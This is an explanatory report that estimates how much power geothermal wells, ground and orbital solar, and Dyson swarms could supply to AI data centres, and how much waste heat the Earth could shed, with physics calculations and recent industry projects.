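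Each cubic kilometre of rock would supply 7.7 gigawatt-years of heat, or about 0.9 gigawatt-years of electricity at 12% conversion. A one-gigawatt data centre would therefore use up the usable heat in slightly more than a cubic kilometre of rock each year.

If the block kept all the heat that flowed up through its base, it would take around 110,000 years to warm up again. Heat from the rock beside it would shorten that time, but heat takes about 8,000 years to spread 500 metres through rock, and the neighbouring rock would cool.

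Heat moves only about 25 metres through rock in 20 years, so the plant has to circulate water within a few tens of metres of all the rock it is meant to cool. A single pipe through the middle of the block would leave almost all of the heat in the rock.

The 12% efficiency is low mainly because of the Carnot limit. For heat supplied at a steady 200 °C, the limit is 38%, but water from a well cools as it gives up heat, and by the time it reaches 100 °C the limit is only 21%. Averaged over the whole drop from 200 to 20 °C, the limit is 22%, so a perfect power plant would get less than twice as much electricity from this water as one that converts 12%.

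### Enhanced geothermal systems

Conventional geothermal plants depend on natural underground reservoirs of hot water or steam, which few places have. Canary Media's *Chart* puts their capacity at about 16.3 GW worldwide. They produced about 97 TWh in 2022, an average of 11 GW, which is a fifth of what data centres used in 2025.

An enhanced geothermal system creates a reservoir in hot rock that has too little water or too few cracks. American researchers drilled the first pilot at Fenton Hill, New Mexico, in 1974, and more than 30 experimental projects have followed, with mixed success.

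The first step is to drill, usually several kilometres down into granite or similar rock. Newer projects then turn the well sideways so a long stretch of it lies in hot rock. Granite wears out drill bits, and heat damages the electronics behind them. Time on site largely determines the cost of a well, so faster drilling saves money.

Next, the crew pumps water into the rock at high pressure. This opens new fractures or makes old ones slip so that their rough faces no longer fit together and water can pass between them. Older projects often pressurized a long stretch of well at once, and a few cracks took most of the water. Engineers now seal off short sections and fracture them one by one, a method borrowed from the oil and gas industry.

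A second well crosses the fractures. Pumps push cold water down the first well, and the water warms as it moves through the fractures and returns to the surface through the second. At these temperatures, most plants pass the heat to another fluid that boils at a lower temperature and drives a turbine, while the water goes back underground. If 60 kilograms of water a second cool by 110 K in the plant, they deliver about 28 megawatts (MW) of heat. At 12% efficiency, that produces 3.4 MW of electricity, some of which runs the pumps.

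The water eventually comes up cooler. The IEA assumes ten years of steady temperature, then a drop of 60 °C over the next ten. Cooling from 200 to 140 °C would halve the maximum work each kilogram of water could do. The water can also cool sooner if one crack carries too much of the flow. The rock around it cools and shrinks, which widens the crack and draws in more water. Operators can restrict the flow there or fracture the rock again, but both are expensive.

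Fracturing can also cause earthquakes, because water under pressure pushes the two sides of a fault apart and reduces the friction that holds them in place. Fracturing in Basel, Switzerland, set off tremors of up to magnitude 3.4, and the project ended in 2009. A magnitude 5.4 earthquake stopped another project in Pohang, South Korea, in 2017. A South Korean government commission concluded in 2019 that the injections had triggered it, though the IEA describes the cause as still under debate. Fracturing in stages and watching for tiny tremors lower the risk but probably can't eliminate it, since nobody can map every fault several kilometres down.

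### Results in the field

The two most useful tests of the newer methods are close together in Utah. Utah FORGE, a research site that the US Department of Energy has funded since 2015, has two steeply angled wells in granite more than 2,400 metres down. In a test lasting about a month in 2024, its operators injected roughly 26 litres of water a second and recovered around 90% of it, at temperatures of up to 188 °C. The site has no power plant, but it publishes its data, which companies seldom do in full.

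The Houston company Fervo Energy first tried horizontal wells and staged fracturing at Project Red in Nevada. In 2023, it reported a flow of 63 litres a second from rock at about 191 °C, enough to generate 3.5 MW of electricity. At its much larger Cape Station project, near Utah FORGE, one well reached 107 kilograms a second in a 2024 test, enough for over 10 MW.

Drilling has also become faster and cheaper. Fervo said its cost per well fell from $9.4 million to $4.8 million over its first few horizontal wells at Cape Station. In 2025, it drilled a vertical well 4.8 km deep in 16 days. According to the Clean Air Task Force (2025), an environmental group that promotes deep geothermal energy, the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory has cut its estimates of drilling costs by up to 24% for vertical wells and 26% for horizontal ones, compared with a 2019 analysis.

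Fervo Energy's Cape Station geothermal plant began supplying the grid on 24 September 2026 and entered commercial operation six days later. Fervo Energy (2026) reports that the first of three identical units took 23 months to build and has a net output of 33 MW. The company expects the other two by January 2027 and another 400 MW in 2028. Project Red has fed the grid since 2023, so the title of Blum (2026), *Fervo brings the first, next-gen geothermal power to the grid*, is slightly misleading. Cape Station is the first next-generation geothermal plant of commercial size on a site without an existing geothermal field.

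Supplying 33 megawatts for 20 years would use the heat from about 0.7 cubic kilometres of rock cooled by 100 K, or about 7 cubic kilometres cooled by 10 K. A few weeks of operation can't show whether the water will reach enough of that rock, and neither can the roughly three years that Project Red has run.

### Closed loops

A closed-loop system doesn't require fracturing the rock. Water circulates through sealed wells and picks up heat through their walls, without touching the rock. Such a system can work almost anywhere, loses little water, and should carry less risk of earthquakes.

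But all of the heat has to reach the well by conduction, so the well has to be very long. The Canadian company Eavor built a demonstration loop in Alberta in 2019 with two branches, each 1.7 km long. It produced 5.6 litres a second at 50 °C, which is warm enough for heating but nearly useless for generating electricity. Eavor's commercial design for Geretsried, in Bavaria, has four loops with about 320 km of wells in total. The expected output is 64 MW of heat or 8.2 MW of electricity, so each megawatt of electricity requires about 39 km of drilling.

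Those wells would cost $640 million, or $78,000 per kilowatt of electricity, at the $2,000 a metre the IEA uses for enhanced systems. An advanced AI data centre, computers included, costs $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt. The wells may cost less than $2,000 a metre, and the plant can also sell heat to nearby towns. Still, closed loops look like a poor way to power AI unless drilling becomes far cheaper.

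### Superhot rock

Above about 374 °C and 221 times atmospheric pressure, water becomes supercritical, a dense fluid that is neither quite liquid nor quite steam. A kilogram at 400 °C and 250 atmospheres carries more heat than a kilogram of liquid water at 200 °C, and an engine can convert a larger share of that heat into work. In theory, it could do about six times as much work, so fewer wells could produce the same power.

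Such a well can be very productive but is hard to keep in service. In 2009, drillers in Iceland accidentally struck magma about 2 km down. In tests, the well, IDDP-1, produced steam at around 450 °C, enough for perhaps 30 MW of electricity. Corrosion and equipment failures forced the operators to shut it in 2012. Hot, deep rock may also be soft enough that fractures slowly close. No superhot plant is online yet, according to Cascade Business News' *Quaise Energy Receives Funding from the Federal Government for Project Obsidian*.

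Quaise Energy hopes to build the first superhot geothermal power plant at the Newberry Volcano in Oregon. *Quaise Energy on track to build world's first power plant* (Casey, 2026) describes two well systems, one in rock averaging 315 °C and the other in rock averaging 365 °C, with a planned output of at least 50 MW from 2030 at the earliest. *Quaise Energy Advances World First Superhot Geothermal Power Plant in Oregon* (Oxford, 2026) explains that each system has one injection well and two production wells. An output of 50 MW would therefore mean 12.5 MW per production well, only slightly more than Fervo's best test in much cooler rock. Quaise advertises up to ten times the power per well of a traditional plant, but its model of the first plant doesn't show a gain that large over the best enhanced geothermal systems.

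Superhot rock is only about 5 km down at Newberry. Quaise says that reaching it in most other places would take wells up to 19 km deep, and that such wells would put it within reach of more than 90% of humanity. The deepest hole so far, on Russia's Kola Peninsula, stopped at 12.3 km after about two decades of work. Quaise wants to replace the drill bit at such depths with a beam of millimetre waves, similar to those in a microwave oven. New Atlas' *Masers are the future of clean energy* reports that Quaise has made a 118-metre hole in Texas with a 100-kilowatt source and is preparing a source ten times as powerful.

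The hard part of drilling with a beam is guiding it down kilometres of pipe, clearing the debris and keeping the hole from collapsing. Supplying the energy is a smaller problem. Vaporising rock takes roughly 25 kilojoules per cubic centimetre. If all the energy of a one-megawatt beam went into the rock, the beam could deepen a 20-centimetre-wide hole by about 4.6 metres an hour and reach 10 km in about 90 days. It would deliver 2.2 gigawatt-hours, worth about $220,000 at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Quaise's newer method breaks the rock into dust, which should take less energy. At moderate depths, ordinary bits already drill faster than 4.6 metres an hour, so the beam would help mainly where heat destroys ordinary bits.

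Conventional drilling is also moving into hotter rock. Mazama Energy, another company at Newberry, has a cooling system that protects equipment in rock at 341 °C and raises drilling speed by 20%, according to Paraskova (2026) in *Google Signs Landmark Superhot Geothermal Deal*.

### What the IEA's 600 terawatts means

The most widely quoted estimate of geothermal potential, from the IEA and the non-profit Project InnerSpace, is that enhanced systems less than 8 km deep could generate about 300,000 exajoules (3 × 10²³ joules) of electricity at under $300 per megawatt-hour. That is equivalent to almost 600 TW of capacity running for 20 years. Only 42 TW of this is at depths of less than 5 km, where most drilling is done now. The United States has over 70 TW of the total. Conventional reservoirs add only about 0.3 TW worldwide.

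To get these numbers, the analysts divided the crust into blocks about one square kilometre in area and 500 metres thick, and estimated the temperature of each. They counted rock between 150 and 250 °C, allowed it to cool by an average of 10 °C, and assumed that plants would recover a fifth of the heat released. They then applied a conversion efficiency that depends on temperature and assumed that plants would run at 80% of capacity.

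The 600 TW figure therefore represents a fixed amount of energy spread over an assumed lifespan. The same energy would supply an average of 475 TW for 20 years, or 20 TW for 475 years. (IEA's *Technology breakthroughs are unlocking huge potential for geothermal energy* summary gives the lifespan as 25 years, but the report's calculation uses 20.) At 12% conversion, producing 475 TW would require extracting heat about 270 times as fast as it flows through the continents. The released heat would warm the planet's surface.

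The estimate is cautious in some ways. It assumes that a cubic kilometre of rock is cooled by 10 °C and a fifth of the heat is recovered, which yields a fiftieth of the electricity in the earlier example, and it leaves out rock hotter than 250 °C. It is generous in others, because it assumes that the methods now on trial in Utah will work in almost every region and omits the cost of grid connections.

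The $300 limit is far above what most electricity buyers would accept, but AI companies might pay it if they couldn't get power elsewhere. An H100 that uses $3,000 of electricity over five years at $100 per megawatt-hour would use $9,000 worth at $300, which is less than a third of the chip's price. The IEA thinks costs could fall by 80% by 2035, to around $50 per megawatt-hour, which implies they are about $250 now. If they do, it estimates the world could economically build as much as 800 GW by 2050. This is over seven times the average power it expects data centres to use in 2030, but only about a seven-hundredth of the technical potential.

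### Contracts with data-centre owners

Data centres need steady power, which a geothermal plant can supply without batteries. Google has signed most of the large contracts so far. The biggest, for 396 MW from Cape Station, runs for 15 years and gives Google an option on about 600 MW more, according to Fakti.bg's *Google to Purchase 396 Megawatts of Geothermal Energy from Fervo*. The contract is meant to support a possible data centre in Utah that still needs official approval.

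| Buyer and developer | Capacity (MW) | Expected start |
|---|---|---|
| Google and Fervo, Utah | 396 | 2028 |
| Google and Ormat, Nevada | up to 150 | 2028 to 2030 |
| Meta and Sage Geosystems | 150 | first phase in 2027 |
| Google and Fervo, Nevada | 115 | not stated |
| Google and Quaise, Oregon | 50 | early 2030s |

Together these come to 861 MW, less than the 946 MW of the Colossus 2 data centre. Some of the projects may also produce less power than planned or be delayed. The Ormat contract, which supplies Google through the utility NV Energy, still needed approval from Nevada's regulator in February 2026, according to Investing News Network's *Ormat Signs 150MW Geothermal Deal to Power Google Data Centers in Nevada*. Sage and Meta had not chosen a site when they announced their agreement in 2024, according to ITPro's *Big tech is investing heavily in geothermal energy for data centers*.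 The electricity from their project will go into the public grid.

### What AI already does underground

Geologists use machine learning to estimate temperatures where nobody has drilled. In 2024, Mohammad Aljubran and Roland Horne of Stanford University published a temperature map of the contiguous United States down to 7 km. They trained a neural network on borehole measurements and penalised predictions that violated the law of heat conduction. The average error was about 6 °C, but few boreholes reach the depths that matter most for enhanced geothermal systems, so the map is hard to check there.

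Similar methods help find natural reservoirs that have no hot springs or steam at the surface. Zanskar, a company in Utah, announced in December 2025 that it had used its models to find one in Nevada, called Big Blind. The company said this was the American industry's first commercially viable find of its kind in over 30 years. Drilling confirmed the heat, which is stronger evidence that the methods work than a good score on old data. However, if natural reservoirs could supply only about 0.3 TW in total, finding more of them would add little power compared with AI's possible growth.

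Reservoir modelling is more important for enhanced systems. A conventional simulator divides the rock into cells and calculates how water and heat move between them, which can take hours for a detailed model. Engineers can train a neural network on many such runs and then use it to approximate a new one in a fraction of a second, which lets them compare thousands of well spacings and pumping rates. However, the network reproduces the simulator's errors, so if the simulator leaves out a fault in the rock, the network will too.

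Neural networks also detect faint tremors in seismic recordings, so operators can see where fractures are growing. Utah FORGE has successfully tested software that estimates the risk of a larger earthquake from live data, so the crew can reduce the pressure in time.

### What more intelligence could change

Cheaper deep drilling and better fracture designs are both physically possible, and drilling offers the largest opportunity. More than nine tenths of the geothermal potential the IEA estimates is below 5 km, so a machine that invented a cheap way to drill that deep could open up over ten times as much power as is available at shallower depths. Better fracture designs could bring water into contact with more rock and delay the drop in temperature.

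Even if the wells were free, geothermal electricity would still cost about $39 per megawatt-hour because of the rest of the plant. This estimate uses an 8% cost of capital over 20 years and the IEA's assumptions of $2,250 per kilowatt for surface equipment and 2% of that each year for upkeep. Better turbines could at most double the output from water at 200 °C, and no design could make rock conduct heat faster or hold more of it.

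A good model could also reduce the number of failed wells, but engineers still have to drill to learn the stress, chemistry and cracks of a particular piece of rock. They can add chemical tracers to the water to see early on whether it is bypassing much of the hot rock, but confirming that a reservoir stays hot for 20 years takes close to 20 years of operation. According to the IEA, permits and bureaucracy mean a new project can take up to a decade. How long the permits take depends mostly on governments and local residents.

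## How much power could come from sunlight, on the ground and in orbit?

About 173,000 TW of sunlight reaches the top of the atmosphere, more than 8,000 times the power humanity uses. Solar farms on 1% of the world's land could generate nearly as much power as humanity now uses in all forms. A panel in orbit collects several times as much light as one on the ground. Very large data centres in orbit are physically possible, but they would be expensive to launch, and Google's first test satellite carries just four AI chips.

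### From the top of the atmosphere to the grid

Above the atmosphere, each square metre facing the Sun receives 1,361 watts. The Earth intercepts a disc of sunlight with the same radius as the planet:

$$1{,}361 \times \pi \times (6.37 \times 10^6)^2 \approx 1.73 \times 10^{17}\ \text{watts}$$

Clouds, air and ground reflect about 30% of incoming sunlight, and the atmosphere absorbs roughly another fifth. Less than 1% of the incoming energy becomes wind. Each square metre of Earth's surface receives about 185 watts, averaged over day and night, all seasons and the whole planet. That is 94,000 TW in total, of which about 27,000 TW falls on land.

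A good panel turns 22% of the light into electricity, or 41 of those 185 watts. Heat, dust and wiring reduce this to about 35 watts. Rows also need gaps so that they don't shade one another, and if panels cover a third of the site, a solar farm averages about 12 watts per square metre of land. Supplying a steady gigawatt therefore takes around 85 square kilometres of solar farm, plus storage for the nights. A wind farm with the same output would cover more than ten times the area. All the data centres of 2025 would need about 4,600 square kilometres of solar farm. Solar farms on 1% of the world's land, an area about the size of Mongolia, would supply 18 TW.

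Solar panels could still become more efficient. A panel made of one light-absorbing material can't convert more than about 33% of the energy in sunlight into electricity, because some light has too little energy to free an electron, and light with more than enough loses the excess as heat. But an endless stack of ideal layers, each tuned to a different colour, could reach about 68% in unconcentrated sunlight.

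### What a 3,000-fold increase would cover

Forethought estimates that solar power on Earth could increase the economy's energy capture about 3,000-fold. That means 60,000 TW if the starting point is all the energy humanity uses, or about 11,000 TW if it is only electricity. Starting from electricity would fit Forethought's calculation, which also uses AI's share of electricity. The table shows the share of the Earth's surface, including oceans, that panels would have to cover to supply this power, assuming no gaps between them and no losses after conversion.

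| Panel efficiency | For 60,000 TW | For 11,000 TW |
|---|---|---|
| 22% (good panels today) | 290% | 53% |
| 33% (limit for one material) | 193% | 35% |
| 68% (limit for an endless stack) | 94% | 17% |

Today's panels could not reach the higher figure even if they covered the whole planet, oceans included. To reach the lower figure, they would have to cover more than half the planet, and land makes up only 29% of the surface. Ideal panels could in principle reach the lower figure by covering about 60% of the land.

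A more believable upper figure is 10% of the land, about as much as the world uses for crops. At 12 watts per square metre, that gives 180 TW, nine times humanity's energy use or about 50 times its electricity use. Floating panels could add to this, but Forethought's number still looks far higher than people would agree to build, and that many dark panels would also heat the ground.

*The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* argues that energy payback time, the time a panel takes to generate the energy used to make it, also limits how fast a solar-powered economy can grow. If all the electricity went into making more panels, solar capacity would grow by a factor of *e*, about 2.7, in each payback time. Today's panels take very roughly a year, so a thousandfold expansion would need at least about seven years (ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9), even with free factories and labour. Better technology could shorten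 the payback time, but only to a limit set by the minimum mass of material in a panel and the minimum energy needed to produce each kilogram.

### What orbit adds

A satellite in a dawn-dusk sun-synchronous orbit has no clouds above it and almost no night, because it follows the line between day and night on the Earth below. The pull of the Earth's equatorial bulge turns the orbital plane once a year, which keeps it facing the Sun. A solar panel in such an orbit can collect up to eight times as much energy per year as one on the ground at mid-latitudes, according to *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind Google's orbital computing project. Compared with a panel in a sunny desert, the gain is closer to five times.

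With 22% efficient cells covering 90% of its area, an orbital panel supplies about 270 watts per square metre, so generating a gigawatt would take 3.7 square kilometres of panels. Older proposals for solar power in space required beaming the energy down to Earth, which was difficult. Google's plan avoids this by putting the computers next to the panels and sending down only the results.

### Does poor cooling rule it out?

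A satellite has no air or water around it to carry heat away, so it has to radiate its waste heat. An ideal surface emits *σT*⁴ watts per square metre, where *T* is its temperature in kelvin and *σ* is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸. At 300 K that is 459 watts per square metre, so radiating a gigawatt takes 2.2 square kilometres of surface, or a flat radiator of 1.1 square kilometres that emits from both sides.

A real radiator sheds somewhat less heat than an ideal one. The next table assumes that it emits 90% as much as an ideal one, stays edge-on to the Sun, and absorbs on each side about 50 watts per square metre of heat emitted by the Earth.

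| Radiator temperature | Ideal emission per side (W/m²) | Net loss per side (W/m²) | Two-sided radiator for 1 GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 K (27 °C) | 459 | 360 | 1.4 km² |
| 330 K (57 °C) | 672 | 555 | 0.9 km² |
| 350 K (77 °C) | 851 | 715 | 0.7 km² |

In every case the radiator is smaller than the 3.7 square kilometres of solar panels that supply the power. Zhu and Zhu argue that poor heat radiation in a vacuum and the energy used for launches prevent orbital computing from growing large enough to relieve the planet's heat load. The areas in the table don't support the radiation claim, because radiator area grows in proportion to panel area.

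In principle, a satellite doesn't need a separate radiator. A flat sheet facing the Sun absorbs about 1,200 watts per square metre and settles at roughly 60 °C by radiating from both sides. If chips on the sheet use the electricity from its solar cells, that energy still becomes heat in the sheet, so the average temperature stays the same. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026) proposes a satellite of this kind. The main difficulty is spreading the heat, because a chip that draws 2 kilowatts needs more than 7 square metres of sheet to power it, and heat pipes have to carry its heat from a few square centimetres to that entire area.

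Pipes and radiators add mass. If radiators weigh 5 to 10 kilograms per square metre, radiating a gigawatt of heat takes 7,000 to 14,000 tonnes of them at 300 K and about half as much at 350 K. *Data Centers in Space* (2026), from the US Congress's audit office, the GAO, warns that space does not cool computers efficiently, which could be a major engineering challenge. The warning is fair, but it describes a design problem rather than a physical barrier.

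Starmind, SpaceX's planned constellation of orbital data centres, gives a real design to check. Szondy (2026), in *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*, lists 110 square metres of double-sided radiators and a peak power of 250 kilowatts per satellite. The average is 175 kilowatts, according to Heffernan (2026), in *One Million Satellites, 175 Gigawatts*. With the same assumptions as in the table, the radiators would have to run at about 86 °C on average and 117 °C at peak. Chips usually have to stay below about 100 °C, and they must be hotter than the radiators they heat. So the average looks feasible, if tight, but the satellite could probably reach its peak only for short periods. (If the 110 square metres already counts both sides, even the average would require about 150 °C, which is too hot.)

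The launch energy is also smaller than Zhu and Zhu suggest. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues estimate that the fuel for Starship, SpaceX's large reusable rocket, costs about $8 per kilogram of payload. At the prices they assume, $8 buys roughly 5.6 kilograms of methane, which releases about 280 megajoules when it burns. Starlink v2 mini, SpaceX's current internet satellite, has a mass of about 20.5 kilograms for each kilowatt its panels supply. A satellite with the same ratio would take a little over two months, or about 4% of a five-year life, to generate as much energy as its launch released.

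### Radiation, repair and communication

Google tested one of its Trillium TPU chips in a proton beam. Behind shielding equivalent to about a centimetre of aluminium, a chip in the planned orbit should receive about 150 rads a year, or 750 over five years. The high-bandwidth memory began showing irregularities at 2,000 rads. Everything else still worked at 15,000 rads, the highest dose in the test.

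The chips survived, but radiation corrupted a result without warning about once per 17 rads, which would be nine times a year for each chip in orbit. Google thinks this is probably acceptable for inference, since a chip producing one answer a second would get about one in 3 million wrong. Training is more vulnerable because thousands of chips depend on one another's results. At the same error rate, a run on 16,000 chips, the number Meta used for Llama 3.1, would have a silent error about every four minutes. Google says the effect on training needs more study.

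Technicians can't replace failed chips in orbit, so the simplest remedy is to launch spares. If 5% of the chips failed each year, 77% would still work after five years. *AI Infrastructure in Space* (2026) argues that designers should aim for service that keeps running and recovers from faults, not just high nominal capacity.

Training also needs fast links between satellites. Commercial laser links carry 1 to 100 gigabits per second, but Google wants about 10,000. The power a laser delivers falls with the square of the distance, so Google would fly the satellites close together. Google's example has 81 satellites within a kilometre of a central point, with neighbours 100 to 200 metres apart. In a laboratory test, Google has sent 800 gigabits per second each way. *Tether-Based Architecture for Solar-Powered Orbital AI Data Centers* (Bargatin, Jin and colleagues, 2025) instead proposes joining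 the computers and panels in a long chain that supplies 2 to 20 megawatts.

The link to the ground is less of a constraint for text. At 1.8 joules per token, a gigawatt of power produces about 560 million tokens a second, or 18 gigabits per second at four bytes per token. NASA sent 200 gigabits per second from orbit by laser in 2023. Video would need far more capacity than text. Clouds can block a laser beam, so an operator would need several ground stations.

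### The price of getting there

At Starlink's 20.5 kilograms per kilowatt, a 700-watt H100 would need about 14 kilograms of satellite. Launching that at $200 a kilogram would cost $2,900, close to the $3,000 of electricity the chip would use over five years on the ground. Launch prices are now between $1,500 and $2,900 a kilogram, according to Free Press Journal's *AI Data Centres In Space?*. At those prices, the launch would cost $22,000 to $42,000, about as much as the chip.

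Google expects launch prices to fall to $200 a kilogram by about 2035, based on a learning curve in which SpaceX's price falls by about 20% each time the total mass it has launched doubles. When the Falcon Heavy rocket entered service, the price was $1,800 a kilogram and SpaceX had launched 400 tonnes. Reaching $200 from there takes almost ten doublings, which means launching another 370,000 tonnes, or about 180 Starship flights a year for ten years.

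Prices have not followed that curve so far. SpaceX has launched more than 10,000 Starlink satellites since then. Even if each weighed only 260 kilograms, like the first version, the total mass launched would have doubled nearly three times, and the price should have fallen to about $950 a kilogram. SpaceX may be keeping the savings, since Google cites estimates that put SpaceX's profit margin as high as 75%. Google separately estimates from Starship's published specifications that launches would cost SpaceX $60 a kilogram or less if it reuses each part ten times.

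At a launch price of $200 a kilogram, Google compares a launch cost of about $810 per kilowatt per year with $570 to $3,000 for electricity at American data centres. This leaves out the cost of building the satellite. To keep the combined cost of launch and construction below $3,000, the panels, radiators and structure would have to cost less than about $530 a kilogram. However, a satellite also replaces the building, cooling plant and grid connection, which the electricity price doesn't include.

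GAO, which has no stake in the outcome, sees both economic and engineering barriers to data centres in orbit. Mobility Engineering's *New Report Outlines Challenges and Opportunities for Orbital Data Centers* summarises GAO's view that viability may depend on supplying power, cooling and communications without adding too much size or weight. The strongest economic argument for orbit is probably that companies can't get enough power on the ground at any price. Saving on electricity isn't a good reason, because electricity is a small part of the cost.

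### Hardware, licences and plans

| Project | Tested in orbit | Planned |
|---|---|---|
| Starcloud | One satellite with an H100, launched in November 2025 | GPU-equipped computing platforms |
| Google Suncatcher | One satellite with four TPUs, launched in October 2026 | Two satellites in 2027 to test laser links, later clusters of 81 |
| SpaceX Starmind | No satellite in service | Up to a million satellites, 175 GW |

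Starcloud, a startup, used its H100 to run one of Google's AI models in orbit. Rojas's *Google tests AI chips in orbit with Project Suncatcher satellite* (2026) reports that Google's own satellite, built with the imaging company Planet, launched on 1 October 2026. Its solar arrays supply about one kilowatt. WXXI News' *Google launches Project Suncatcher, a step towards AI data centers in space* (2026) reports that the chips will run for only 15 minutes at a time because of heat, and that the radiators are among the heaviest parts. Travis Beals, who leads the project, called it "a very minimal test". Google hopes the satellite will last a year.

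SpaceX's plan is far larger but is still mostly a proposal. The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) conditionally approved it on 25 November 2026. IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump's FCC Clears Elon Musk's Million-Satellite Plan Despite Concerns Over Collisions* (2026) lists the deadlines: one satellite in service by November 2033, 100,000 by 2035, 500,000 by 2038 and the full million by 2040. SpaceX has said it could start as early as 2028. It now has just over 11,000 Starlink satellites in orbit.

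The approval requires SpaceX to file a final plan for limiting debris before it deploys anything above 600 kilometres. That condition would apply to the entire sample layout in SpaceX's March filing, *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026), which places all 998,240 satellites above 680 kilometres. Half of them would follow orbits tilted about 30 degrees to the equator and spend around a third of most orbits in the Earth's shadow, where they would need batteries or have to stop working.

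The full constellation would supply about three times the average power of all data centres in 2025. At Starlink's mass per kilowatt, it would weigh 3.6 million tonnes and take 18,000 Starship flights to launch, each carrying 200 tonnes. If satellites lasted five years, replacing them would take ten flights a day. SpaceX says Starship will eventually lift millions of tonnes a year.

*The heart of Starmind* (Wall, 2026) reports that NVIDIA announced a computing platform for the satellites on 1 December. SpaceX, however, warned investors that its orbital computing was unproven and might never be commercially viable, according to a Reuters report cited in Via Satellite's *Space Is Coming for Silicon* (2026). In *Orbital data centers' feasibility gap is a governance risk*, Tokos (2026) objects that SpaceX nevertheless relied on the idea when it sold shares to the public.

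### All of the Sun's light

SpaceX describes the constellation as a "first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization", according to a notice from the FCC (2026). In 1964 the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed ranking civilisations by their power use. A civilisation at his second level uses the whole output of its star. The Sun emits 3.86 × 10²⁶ watts, and 175 GW is less than a quadrillionth of that.

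Forethought estimates that capturing all of the Sun's output would provide a billion times as much energy as solar power on Earth. This is about right for Forethought's baseline, since the Sun emits 2.2 billion times as much light as the Earth intercepts. Capturing all of that output with 22% efficient collectors would provide about 500 billion times the 180 TW available from a tenth of the land.

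The physicist Freeman Dyson suggested in 1960 that a civilisation could surround its star with collectors. No known material could support a rigid shell of that size, so the usual proposal is a Dyson swarm, a vast number of separate satellites. The need to shed heat determines how large a complete swarm must be. Collectors absorb any heat that others radiate inwards, so all the heat has to leave from the outer side. At the Earth's distance from the Sun, the swarm would settle at about 394 K, or 121 °C, which is too hot for present chips. To run at 300 K, it would need 8.4 × 10²³ square metres of collectors, placed about 1.7 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is.

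Assume the panels have a mass of one kilogram per square metre, which is less than a fifth of the figure for a Starlink satellite. That swarm would then have 2.5 times the mass of Mercury, and the hotter one would have about 86% of Mercury's mass. The whole asteroid belt contains less than 1% of the mass needed for either swarm.

Builders would therefore have to take apart a planet. Lifting all of Mercury's material out of its own gravity would take about 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules, which is nearly 3 billion years of humanity's energy use but only 77 minutes of the Sun's output. So the first collectors would have to power the construction of the next. In full sunlight at the Earth's distance, the time a panel takes to generate the energy used to make it would fall from a year to about six weeks. Growing from one square kilometre to the hotter swarm would take 40 times that long, or around five years,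 if energy were the only constraint. But the project would also need mines, factories and transport that could copy themselves in space, and nobody has built a self-copying factory even on Earth.

A partial swarm would need much less material. One that caught a millionth of the Sun's output would collect over 2,000 times as much sunlight as reaches the Earth. At one kilogram per square metre, its material could come from a single asteroid about 60 kilometres across.

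## How much waste heat could the Earth shed?

If humanity released 2,000 TW of heat, a hundred times as much as now, the Earth would eventually warm by about 3 °C. 2,000 TW isn't a sharp limit, because the Earth radiates more heat as it warms. The 0.055 TW from all the data centres of 2025 warms the planet by less than a ten-thousandth of a degree.

### The radiation balance

Like a satellite, the Earth can lose heat only by radiation, at *σT*⁴ watts per square metre for an ideal surface. The planet absorbs about 121,000 TW of the 173,000 TW of sunlight that reaches it and reflects the rest. Spread over the whole surface, that is 238 watts per square metre. To stay at a steady temperature, the Earth has to radiate the same amount:

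$$\sigma T^4 = 238 \quad\Rightarrow\quad T \approx 255\ \text{K}$$

The Earth radiates as much heat to space as a black body at −18 °C, but its surface averages about 15 °C. Greenhouse gases cause the difference by absorbing most of the infrared radiation from the ground, so the radiation that reaches space comes mostly from colder air several kilometres up.

If machines release another *F* watts per square metre, the temperature has to rise until the planet radiates that too:

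$$T_\text{new} = 255 \times \left(\frac{238 + F}{238}\right)^{1/4}$$

For small additions, this works out at 0.27 °C for each extra watt per square metre. The real figure is higher because warming causes further warming. Warm air holds more water vapour, which is a greenhouse gas, and melting ice exposes darker ground and sea. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change estimates that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air traps about 3.9 watts per square metre and eventually warms the planet by about 3 °C. That is roughly 0.8 °C per watt per square metre, and a watt of waste heat should have about the same effect as a watt trapped by carbon dioxide.

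| Heat released (TW) | Relative to today | Watts per m² | Warming from radiation alone (°C) | Warming with side effects (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| 200 | 10 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 2,000 | 100 | 3.9 | 1.0 | 3 |
| 20,000 | 1,000 | 39 | 10 | 31 or more |

The last figure is only a guide, because the 0.8 °C rule doesn't hold for changes that large. At 20,000 TW, the Earth would have to radiate 277 watts per square metre. Calculations suggest an atmosphere saturated with water vapour can't radiate more than about 280 to 300, however hot the ground gets. If the Earth had to radiate more than that, the surface would keep heating until the oceans evaporated, which climate scientists call a runaway greenhouse. Dry regions let more heat escape, so the real threshold may be somewhat higher. But a thousandfold rise in power use, which some forecasters expect AI to bring,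 would be catastrophic if all the heat were new and stayed on Earth.

The warming would also take time. The oceans absorb so much heat that the full effect would take centuries to appear.

Waste heat is already noticeable in some regions. *Anthropogenic Heat Flux*, a page from the American atmospheric research consortium UCAR, gives an average of 0.39 watts per square metre over the continental United States and 0.68, or 17 times the global average, over western Europe. A gigawatt data centre on a site of ten square kilometres would release 100 watts per square metre, more than half as much as the average sunlight at the Earth's surface. Wind soon carries most of this heat away, so it's a problem for the site and its neighbours rather than for the planet.

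### Which energy sources add heat?

These figures apply only to heat the Earth would not otherwise radiate. How much of a data centre's heat is additional depends on where its electricity comes from.

Wind power adds almost no heat to the Earth, because friction would have turned the wind's energy into heat anyway. A turbine just moves that heat to where people use the electricity.

Fossil fuels, fission and fusion all release energy that would otherwise have stayed in the fuel. This energy includes the heat lost at the power station. A nuclear plant that is 33% efficient releases three joules of heat for each joule of electricity, two at the plant and one where the electricity is used. A fusion plant that used its heat to drive a steam turbine would have similar losses.

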